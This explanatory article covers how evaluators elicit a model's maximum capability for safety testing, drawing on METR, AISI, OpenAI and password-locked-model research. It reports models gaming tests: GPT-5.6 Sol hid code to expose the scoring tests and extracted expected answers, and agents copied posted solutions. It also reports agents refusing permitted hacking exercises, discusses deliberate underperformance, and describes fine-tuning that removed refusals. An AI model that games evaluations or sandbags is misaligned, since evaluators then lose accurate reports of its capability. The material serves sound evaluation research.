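| | Amateur with a subscription | Criminal group with the weights |
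|---|---|---|
| Skill | Copies prompts from public forums | Has trained models and broken into networks |
| Access | The public chatbot, with its safeguards | The model itself, with no safeguards |
| Compute | $200 | $500,000 |
| What the evaluator should try | Published prompts, free scaffolds, a few retries | Fine-tuning, a purpose-built scaffold, thousands of attempts |

Outsiders often find better techniques soon after a release, so the Frontier Model Forum also advises evaluators to leave a margin for improvement or say when they will repeat the test.

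Evaluators should write the budget down before they see any scores. Otherwise, an evaluator could stop after three prompts to keep the score low or go on to thirty in the hope of raising it.

### METR's guidelines

In 2024 METR published guidelines for estimating what an AI agent could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation. The evaluator improves the agent on a development set of tasks and takes the final score from a separate test set. On its *Resources* page, METR hopes that a small, experienced team could finish the work within a month.

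The evaluator begins with basic elicitation. The model needs enough fine-tuning to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal, and it should have the best scaffold available. The scaffold should at least let the model reason in writing, run commands and see the results, and keep track of a task too long for its context. If several versions of the model or the scaffold exist, the evaluator uses the one that performs best. The agent should be no worse than older models at basic things such as using a tool in the right format. If it is worse, the setup is probably at fault.

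Next, the evaluator runs the agent on the development tasks, reads what went wrong and sorts the failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | On the development tasks | On the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug in the scaffold cuts off the end of the instructions | Fix it | Fix it and run the task again, repair the damage and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to improve the model or scaffold | Leave it as a failure |
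| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Look for a fix, or decide to patch each case by hand | Patch it if that was the decision; otherwise leave it |

A spurious failure reveals little about a model's ability, and the remedy for it works on nearly every task. METR classes refusals as spurious, along with cases where a model wrongly says it can't use the internet, or does half the job and suggests that someone else finish it. An attentive person without special knowledge can spot such a failure, and it usually recurs in the same direction. For example, if a model always underestimates how many tokens a method will use, some training could correct the error. If it guesses too high on some tasks and too low on others, METR counts the failure as real, since no simple correction would help.

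Trade-offs are harder to recognize. If the agent's browser can't display a page it needs, METR treats the failure as a trade-off when the repair would help with only that one website, even though the failure looks like a bug. METR's reason is that an evaluator could keep making such repairs until the agent suited only the development tasks.

The evaluator keeps improving the agent until no spurious failures remain on the development tasks. The evaluator also addresses the more serious kinds of failure, but may stop after dealing with the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing. The agent then attempts the test tasks, and the evaluator treats each failure as the table describes and records why it happened. An outside reviewer can compare these explanations with the transcripts.

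The evaluator also has to check for overfitting, which means improving the agent in ways that work only on the tasks used to develop it. Suppose the agent scores 72 percent on the development tasks and 51 percent on test tasks of similar difficulty. The gap suggests overfitting, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two sets. METR recommends also running a less specialized version of the agent on the test tasks. If that version scores 58 percent, some of the tuning has made the agent worse on the test tasks.

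Erratic scores are another warning sign. METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of the same task. Its tools may be crashing, the instructions may be ambiguous, or a lucky guess may be enough for a high score.

Finally, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that their safety margin allows for what others may achieve later. METR accepts that a team trying 100 strategies might find one that works, and asks only that the evaluators have not ignored a known method that would predictably help. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the score.

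METR described these recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation using them, or shown that the three kinds of failure are distinct. The riskiest part is correcting failures on the test tasks, because the evaluator looks for reasons to excuse failed runs and may not examine successful ones as closely. If an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks and the evaluator wrongly excuses five of its failures, the score rises to 55. METR has a stricter rule for throwing out successes, because a developer who wanted a low score could dismiss many of them as flukes. Overestimating a model's capability is usually safer than underestimating it when judging whether the model is dangerous, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to buy the model.

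### Current practice

Evaluators still use much of this approach. The Frontier Model Forum similarly sorts failures into problems that are easy to fix, limits that some adversaries could overcome in particular situations, and fundamental limits. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and gives its researchers a checklist. They choose a baseline to tell whether a new prompt or scaffold helped, and run a small pilot study before the main experiment. They fix glaring failures, keep test material separate from practice material, and try prompting techniques that might raise the score. They also report the experiments that didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat them.

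The most laborious part is reading the transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) collects methods from AISI, METR, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and others. In its main example, an agent scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The researchers read some of the failed runs and found that the agent had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. Searching the other transcripts for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found only some of the refusals, because models phrase refusals in many ways.

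For large collections of transcripts, Dubois and colleagues suggest using another language model to search for problems and checking its findings against human judgment. They also recommend deliberately choosing some transcripts, such as runs that hit the token limit, which may mean the budget was too small, and successes that took very few steps, which may involve a shortcut. In one benchmark, researchers discovered only later that error messages had shown the agent a file path containing the word "benchmark", revealing that it was being tested.

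Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for access. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A team with only the public product could not have run all the same tests.

Outsiders often can't tell how thoroughly a developer searched for its model's best performance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared what the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. None of the three reports gave full details of how the developer elicited the model's performance.

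### When prompting is enough

Fine-tuning takes more access, data and skill than prompting, so an evaluator needs a reason to use it. Prompts and scaffolds are usually enough if the adversary can't train the model and the evaluator has a version that doesn't refuse. The case for fine-tuning is strongest when the developer plans to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can fine-tune them too. Evaluators may also need it when the model keeps making a mistake that prompting doesn't fix but training might.

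*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b by fine-tuning it before releasing the weights. The researchers assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, specialist data, good training software and a compute budget of millions of dollars, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. Acting as this adversary, they made a version that almost never refused requests. They then trained the model further on biology tasks with web access and on hacking exercises.

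Scores in biology rose substantially. On one set of written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the experts' score. The trained version did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though some of its training targeted that skill. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's own biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold.

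Training on hacking raised the score on professional-level exercises only slightly, by less than the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, where an agent has to complete many steps in sequence, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to the end of refusals and to web browsing. An evaluator might therefore have found much of that gain without any specialist training, by giving a good search tool to a version of the model that didn't refuse. Neither change could help much with hacking, because the original model had never refused those exercises and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent of cases. The model failed at hacking mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up too soon, and its earlier training had already worked extensively on such general skills. This evidence comes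 from only one model, though, and a model with less training in those skills might gain more from fine-tuning.

The study also tried other ways of raising the hacking score. Only repeated attempts could add more than four points, and only if the adversary could make enough of them. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75 percent of the professional-level exercises if it had 367 tries at each. They thought this many tries might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Evaluators who set a limit on attempts should state which kind of attacker it represents.

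OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either area even after this training. That is good evidence about what the assumed adversary could achieve, but it doesn't establish the most the model can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their scaffolds simple. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models they used for comparison, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become.

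METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it had adopted nine. OpenAI followed a recommendation to specify the adversary's compute, expertise and data. METR also recommended checking a test of laboratory procedures, an earlier version of which turned out to have overstated performance. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds internally, but it did not publish the scores that would have counted as "High". METR also noted that the budget did not cover a biology company that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the result.

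### The luckiest of twenty prompts

An evaluator who tries many configurations and reports the best result will tend to report too high a score, even if every run is honest. Suppose 20 prompts all work equally well, and the model's true accuracy with each is 60 percent. The evaluator scores every prompt on 100 questions. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true value by chance, is

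√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points

A single prompt will usually score between 55 and 65 percent. But the highest of 20 independent scores lies, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. With a true value of 60 percent and a standard error of 4.9 points, the top-scoring prompt is expected to score 60 + 1.87 × 4.9, or about 69 percent. The nine-point gain is only apparent, because that prompt is no better than the other 19.

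This calculation assumes that each prompt gets its own 100 questions. If all 20 share the same questions, an easy set raises every score, so the scores differ less by chance. With a correlation of 0.75 between the scores, the bias is half as large and the winner is expected to score about 65 percent. The evaluator can remove the bias by running the winner on 100 new questions, where its expected score is 60 percent, with the same standard error of 4.9 points.

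The remedy is to keep the questions for choosing a configuration apart from the questions for scoring it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing them into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 questions, for trying things out and reading the answers closely
- a tuning set of about 70 to 80 percent, for choosing prompts and settings
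- an evaluation set of about 20 to 30 percent, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the configuration is final

Most of the questions go to tuning because a small tuning set often leads to choosing the wrong prompt. Suppose one of the 20 prompts has an accuracy of 66 percent and the others have 60 percent. With 100 independent questions for each prompt, the best prompt will score highest only about three times in ten. With 400, it will score highest about seven times in ten.

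The drawback is a small final test. A quarter of Cybench is ten exercises, and a model that solves five of them might have a true success rate from about 20 to 80 percent. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions in a set usually matters more than the set's share of the total. With a benchmark as small as Cybench, it makes more sense to tune on other exercises and keep all 40 for the final score. Wallace and colleagues similarly trained on 264 easier or unclassified hacking exercises, used Cybench to decide when to stop training, and saved the professional-level exercises for the final test.

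An evaluator who sees a disappointing final score, changes the prompt and reruns the same questions is using the evaluation set for tuning, which makes it less valuable as a test. The network therefore asks evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded, so that readers can see how much selection went into the reported score.

### Memorized answers

Fresh questions don't help if the model saw them in training. The surest protection is to use unpublished questions. For one of the biology tests in OpenAI's study, experts wrote out laboratory procedures they had used themselves that were not online, then added errors for the model to find.

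For older tests, the evaluator has to look for signs that the model memorized the answers. The model may quote a known solution word for word, reason badly but still reach the right answer, or write a long program correctly at the first attempt when anyone working the problem out would need to test and debug. METR advises evaluators to drop such a task and recalculate the score, but warns them not to drop a task only because the model did unusually well on it, since this would remove real ability from the estimate.

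### Cheating

Agents can also use their tools to look up answers instead of working them out. CAISI built a program to search its old transcripts for cheating. On Cybench, it found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved an exercise with the help of a solution posted online, and one in which o3 did. It found none for the other models it checked. The effect was larger in another case that CAISI cites, where scores fell by about 15 percent when researchers blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks.

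GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that METR could not get a reliable result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test. On one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

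| How METR counted the runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

None of these three options is clearly right. Counting the shortcut solutions as failures can make the estimate too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR did not treat any of the three results as a robust measurement. It relied on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

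A better solution is to close the loophole and run the task again, though the agent may find another. Evaluators can cut off internet access where the task doesn't need it and keep the answers and scoring code out of the agent's reach. If the agent needs the web, they can block particular sites. Wallace and colleagues blocked sites that had published solutions to their hacking exercises and any page that contained the answer, and they saw no cheating through the browser.

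It is hard to predict which models will cheat. The Decoder reports that cheating rates in AISI's 2026 hacking tests ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, with no clear link to capability. Earlier research that CAISI cites found that more capable models generally cheated more on versions of well-known benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. METR believes the wording of the prompt and the task can also affect the rate. Evaluators therefore have to check each model in each configuration. AISI says its staff read transcripts for all its published capability tests to make sure that cheating has not inflated the results.

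### When the success belongs to the human

Evaluators can also supply too much of the answer themselves. Suppose a model can't repair the ticketing program that charges children the adult fare, and the tester adds one of these hints to the prompt:

1. "Run the program after each change to check that it works."
2. "The fare rules are in a separate file."
3. "The program compares the child's age with the wrong number."

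The first hint is ordinary elicitation because it would be good advice for almost any programming task, and the tester could have written it without knowing what was wrong. METR allows advice that could go into every prompt, such as the current date or an explanation of how the scaffold works. But if the model fails for lack of advice that helps with only one task, METR counts the failure as real.

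The second hint saves the model some searching, and whether it is fair depends on the budget. A railway employee would know where the fare rules are, but an outsider would not. The third hint gives away the diagnosis and leaves only the correction, so a test that includes it no longer measures whether the model can find faults.

Hints can still be useful if the evaluator reports results with and without them. In OpenAI's study, no model could complete an attack on the simulated networks unaided, and the runs with hints showed whether a model could get further with some direction. The results with hints matter if an adversary could give the same direction. The evaluator has to be careful about where the hints come from, because someone who has read the solution can steer a model past every wrong turn, and a real attacker would not have the solution.

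When the budget includes an expert who works closely with the model, the evaluator should also test what the expert can do alone. If a security specialist breaks into 12 practice networks with the model's help and 11 without it, the score of 12 measures what the two can do together, and the specialist already had most of that ability.

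## Judging how far the best score falls short of the maximum

Suppose an evaluator searches for a month, and the best configuration solves 62 of 100 new questions. The model's maximum within that budget is then at least about 62 percent, or, more cautiously, 52 percent after allowing for the margin of error. Even this lower bound holds only if the score is valid, and cheating can inflate a score. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

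To set an upper bound, the evaluator has to assume that no untried configuration would beat the best one tried by more than some margin m. If m is 10 points, the maximum is at most about 72 percent, plus the margin of error. Evaluators can't get m from the score itself, so they have to estimate it from other evidence, such as how much further work has raised the scores of similar models. Any such upper bound is unreliable if the model underperforms on purpose, because Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that no test of behavior can distinguish a weaker model from a perfect imitation of it.

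### What further work added to GPT-4

In 2024 METR tried to measure the gap by improving one model in stages. It used several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming puzzles, broken servers to repair and questions that required searching the web. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents. Each run could use up to 500,000 tokens, a limit METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

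GPT-4 solved 5 percent of the tasks in a simple scaffold before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30 percent in the same scaffold. METR then added tools for editing files, browsing the web and looking at images. It also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. With these additions, GPT-4 solved 38 percent.

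METR's own gain of 8 points was not statistically significant. Each of the two scores had a margin of error of 6 points, so by a rough calculation the true gain could have been anywhere from zero to about 16 points. An evaluator who took a value of m from this experiment should therefore not have chosen one much below 16.

METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to improve an agent dramatically once the developer has trained the model competently, though it expected substantial room for improvement to remain. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the increase from 5 to 30 percent may exaggerate what OpenAI's training added. METR had also favored tasks that agents of the time had some chance of solving, which tends to widen the differences between them. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it never trained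 the agent on examples of people doing such tasks. Developers may also have done less to improve their models at dangerous tasks than at ordinary ones, which would leave others more room to improve them.

### Gains measured in training compute

Eight points on one set of tasks may be a bigger improvement than eight points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Suppose a model trained with an amount of compute C gets a higher score once it has a search tool. The researcher estimates the compute, C′, needed to train a model that reaches the higher score without the tool. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ ÷ C.

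For example, researchers fine-tuned a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Learning to use the tools was therefore worth more than a roughly 20-fold increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they studied were worth more than a 5-fold increase, and some more than a 20-fold increase. The fine-tuning these enhancements required typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, but some enhancements raised the cost of running the model, in some cases 100-fold or more.

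These numbers are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the results they took from other papers often gave only a lower bound. Many of the gains were also narrow. Training a model on examples of people following instructions produced a more than 3,900-fold gain on tests of following instructions, but no gain on many other language tests. An evaluator also cannot simply add the published gains to a current model's score, because developers have since built many of these enhancements into their products.

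### Larger token budgets

GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by the time they reached METR's limit of 500,000 tokens. More recent models keep improving with much larger budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests that AISI and the security company Irregular each ran on their own private hacking tasks. Both found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. The models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

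AISI expresses some of its later results as time horizons, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but with a success rate of 80 percent instead of 50. To estimate a horizon, evaluators work out how long each task would take a human expert, measure how often the model succeeds, and fit a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen rate. A two-hour horizon means the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, if those tasks resemble the ones in the test. The model may take much more or less time than the expert.

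According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lifts the leading models' estimated time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Across models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizons was also about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. That increase would shorten the doubling time from 4.7 months, AISI's earlier estimate at the smaller budget, to about three months.

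A cap on tokens affects the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that a task that takes an expert ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Suppose a model needs 1 million tokens for a one-hour task and proportionally more for longer ones. With a cap of 2.5 million, it runs out on any task longer than two and a half hours, however good it is at hacking, while with a cap of 50 million it has enough tokens for a 50-hour task. Its score on one-hour tasks is the same under both caps, so the lower cap reduces its scores only on longer tasks.

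Real tasks follow this rule only loosely. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's main hacking suite, each at least eight hours long, within 2.5 million tokens.

The figure of 14 hours is also less certain than the direction of the change. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, and experts had timed only a little over a third of the tasks. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14 hours comes from extending the curve past the longest one. AISI wrote at the time that without the small cap, the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon.

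Outside hacking, the results are mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's July results, tested six models on five other benchmarks with far more tokens than usual. The models could submit many answers in a run, and the best one counted. The paper also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

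| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget tested | Average gain | One long run, then ten short ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 66%, 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 67%, 70% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 63%, 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 42%, 61% |
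| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 50%, 78% |

The gain depends heavily on the evaluator's starting token budget. AISI reports that scores on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25 percent when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. But evaluators already use large budgets for these benchmarks, and exceeding those budgets added very little. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gains there and on Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models.

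On HealthBench, every model's score plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens. The best of ten separate runs scored far higher than a single run, so the models could do better than their plateau scores. (The last column counts a HealthBench answer as a success if it scored above 0.38, the median.) To benefit from the ten runs, someone would have to recognize the best answer. The models were not very good at this and often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

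### Whether the old and new results conflict

METR's further work on GPT-4 added 8 points, while AISI's larger budget added 12 hours to the time horizon. These results are compatible because METR improved the scaffold at a fixed budget, while AISI raised the budget and kept a simple scaffold. METR's tasks were also short, so a budget of 50 million tokens would probably have made little difference. AISI says that until late 2025 a larger budget rarely changed results, because models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes.

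Some of the contrast comes from the units, because a modest gain in percentage points can be a large gain in hours. If a model's success rate falls by 5 points each time tasks double in length, a change that raises the rate by 14 points at every length extends the model's 80 percent horizon by 2.8 doublings, for example from 2 hours to 14. Equal multiples of time can also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 software tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

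However, METR's tentative conclusion from 2024 is no longer reliable. It concerned how hard it is to improve an agent once the developer has trained the model well, and simply raising the token limit now improves scores on long hacking tasks by a large amount. An evaluator who tested a current hacking agent at 2.5 million tokens and allowed 8 points for better elicitation would probably underestimate the agent badly. The same allowance for extra tokens would be too large for a single long run on medical questions.

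### The best answer from 21 models

Another way to get a higher score is to ask several models and keep the best answer. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 models on 16 benchmarks, using ten answers per question from each model. Its subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", is easy to misread because the 82 percent is a reduction in the error rate.

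On average, the best single model for each benchmark answered 82.4 percent of the questions correctly. A perfect judge choosing from all 210 answers would have reached 95.2 percent, about 13 points more. Fowler and colleagues averaged the percentage of errors removed on each benchmark, which gives a lot of weight to benchmarks with few errors left. On one set of Python exercises, the score rose from 97.4 to 100 percent, removing all the errors. On Terminal-Bench, it rose far more, from 40.8 to 74.2 percent, but this removed only 56 percent of the errors.

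The abstract describes the comparison as matched in cost, but the paper's detailed results for the 82 percent show the average cost rising about 55-fold. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that these results also assume the judge is free and never makes a mistake.

Even with such a judge, 95.2 percent would not be any one model's maximum. Suppose model A can solve only questions 1 to 6 of a ten-question test, and model B can solve only questions 5 to 10. Each model's maximum across all configurations is 60 percent, but a perfect judge with access to both would score 100 percent.

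A perfect judge also selects correct answers that were lucky guesses. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each, the judge scored 100 percent with one answer from each of the 21 models. But 21 independent random guesses would include the right option 99.8 percent of the time, so the judge would have scored nearly as well if every model had guessed at random.

Selecting among answers is fair when the budget covers many attempts by the same model and the user can check them reliably, as the mathematician can with proof-checking software. Without such a check, much of the promised gain may be unattainable. *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (2026) reports on predicting which students would drop out of online courses. A perfect selector would have beaten the best single model by 6.3 points, but every selector the researchers trained scored close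 to that model, and none recovered the gain. The evidence on language models is a little more encouraging. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that a language model choosing among answers could recover much of the possible gain on some benchmarks.

The combined score is more useful to an official who wants to know what an attacker with access to all 21 models could do. An attacker can often see which attempt worked. But the official would learn little from it about how dangerous any one model is.

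### Models with a known hidden ability

Evaluators can't normally tell how far a model's best observed score falls short of its maximum, because they don't know the maximum. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by training a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password, and could judge the result against the model's score with the password.

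They did this for programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code. When answers were long, fine-tuning the locked model on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer teaches the model less than a full solution. Examples from one subject often unlocked other subjects too, even when those had a different password.

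Examples from a weaker model worked less well. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, the locked model did better than Llama but often stayed far below its score with the password, and more examples didn't help. This matters for the most advanced models, which may be better at a task than any person or model that could supply the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this result weakens the evidence from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on fine-tuning with examples from an earlier Claude.

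They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults, provided the locked model sometimes produced a good answer by itself. In mathematics, a model imitating a very weak one almost never produced a good answer, so training had little to reward.

This kind of test can also measure how much an elicitation procedure misses. Suppose a locked model scores 70 percent with its password, and a team without the password gets it to 63 percent. The procedure missed 7 points, which is at least a starting point for estimating m. If the team had reached only 40 percent, nobody should rely on its procedure to show that a model cannot do something.

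A good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because real hidden abilities may be harder to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong models specifically on these tasks, which may have made the ability easier to recover. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. The score with the password also reflects only what the right prompt could bring out, not what the model might gain from tools, a better scaffold or a larger token budget. AISI's results show that a larger budget alone can add a great deal.

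### When to stop searching

The most common reason to stop increasing the budget is a plateau, where more tokens or more attempts no longer raise the score. To recognize one, the evaluator should look at how many points each doubling of the budget adds. AISI found that every doubling added about the same number of points on its hacking tasks. In its illustration, a model solves 5 percent of tasks at 2 million tokens and 30 percent at 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. On a graph with a linear scale, this curve would look almost flat at the end, because going from 48 million to 50 million tokens adds only a third of a point. But doubling the budget again, to 100 million, would add another 5 points.

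McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak when the score is rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. They estimate this from the last doubling:

growth = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

If a model scores 60.0 percent at 5 million tokens and 60.6 percent at 10 million, its score grows by 0.6 ÷ 0.301, or about 2 points, per tenfold increase in tokens, so by this standard it is still improving. On AISI's hacking suite, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

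Even a real plateau applies only to the setup that produced it, as the ten separate runs on HealthBench showed. Some plateaus come from the test itself. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) warns against concluding from a near-zero gain on Cybench that DeepSeek v4 Pro can't benefit from a larger budget, because the researchers had capped its runs at a low limit. A model that already solves almost every task will also plateau, because its score has little room to rise.

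Extrapolating from a few attempts per task saves money, but it can give a very uncertain estimate of what a model could achieve with many more. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a certain task on each attempt. In 16 attempts it will almost certainly fail every time, as it would if the task were impossible for it. In 1,000 attempts, it has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) used published data to work out how much 16 attempts per task can reveal about the failure rate after 1,000. That failure rate remained uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and by a factor of more than 2,600 in the worst. Making more attempts at each task can reduce this uncertainty, but adding more tasks doesn't remove it. An evaluator can still extrapolate by assuming a particular pattern of difficulty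 across tasks, but the accuracy of the forecast then depends on that assumption.

Evaluators can also use cost to decide when to stop raising the budget. Irregular suggests dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget where it is lowest is sensible for someone who wants results at a good price. But the model's score at that budget isn't its maximum, and an attacker who needs to break into one particular network may be willing to pay more.

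An evaluator may also stop trying to raise a score because a second team has tried to beat it and failed. That failure is reassuring only if the team had a good chance of succeeding. When METR ran two publicly available scaffolds with the same model, both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold. If their developers had been the second team, their failure would not have shown that METR's score was near the maximum, because it is easy to build a worse scaffold.

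Suppose a better configuration exists, and any competent team has a 30 percent chance of finding it in a month. Two teams working independently will both miss it 49 percent of the time, and five teams will all miss it 17 percent of the time. Real teams read the same papers and try the same techniques, so the chance that they all miss it is higher. A second team should therefore start from the first team's best configuration, reproduce its score, and then try different methods.

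Evaluators add a safety margin to allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet, which neither a plateau nor a second team can account for. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers keep a "safety buffer" by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. The margin in METR's guidelines also has to cover improvements that the developer makes before the next round of tests, and what outsiders could do with stolen weights.

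It is hard to say how large the margin should be. Suppose a company decides that a model needs extra safeguards once its time horizon on hacking tasks reaches 8 hours, and leaves a margin by acting at 4 hours. It tests a model with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, gets a horizon of 2 hours, and releases it without the safeguards. If AISI's estimate for the leading models holds for this one, its horizon at 50 million tokens is 14 hours. A sevenfold margin would have been enough in this case, but it would also have imposed safeguards on models that gain almost nothing from extra tokens. The company would do better to run the test at 50 million tokens, which cost about $10 a run on average in AISI's March tests, and keep the margin for improvements it cannot test.

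## Comparing and reporting the two kinds of score

Two models' scores may differ because of the models, their configurations or the tasks. Companies choose which scores to publish when they launch a model, and some have compared a carefully elicited score for their own model with a default score for a rival's. Academic researchers more often understate capability by presenting a default score as the limit of what AI can do.

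### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra, its largest model at the time. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) called it the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. On its web page for the model, Google compared Gemini Ultra's score of 90.0 percent with 86.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4, and noted in small print that the prompting techniques differed.

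The two figures were produced in very different ways. OpenAI reported GPT-4's figure, using a prompt with five worked examples. For Gemini's figure, Google had the model write out its reasoning and answer each question 32 times. Google used the most common answer if enough of the 32 agreed, and otherwise used the answer to which Gemini assigned the highest probability without written reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement using separate validation questions.

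This is a fair way to elicit a model's ability, since it doesn't require knowing the right answer. But Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), includes scores for both models under several methods, and Gemini is ahead under only one of those methods.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Most likely answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
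| 32 reasoned answers, taking the most common | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 32 reasoned answers, with the fallback when they disagree | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points in the top row, and Gemini leads by 2.7 in the bottom row, the only row where Gemini scores above the human experts' 89.8 percent.

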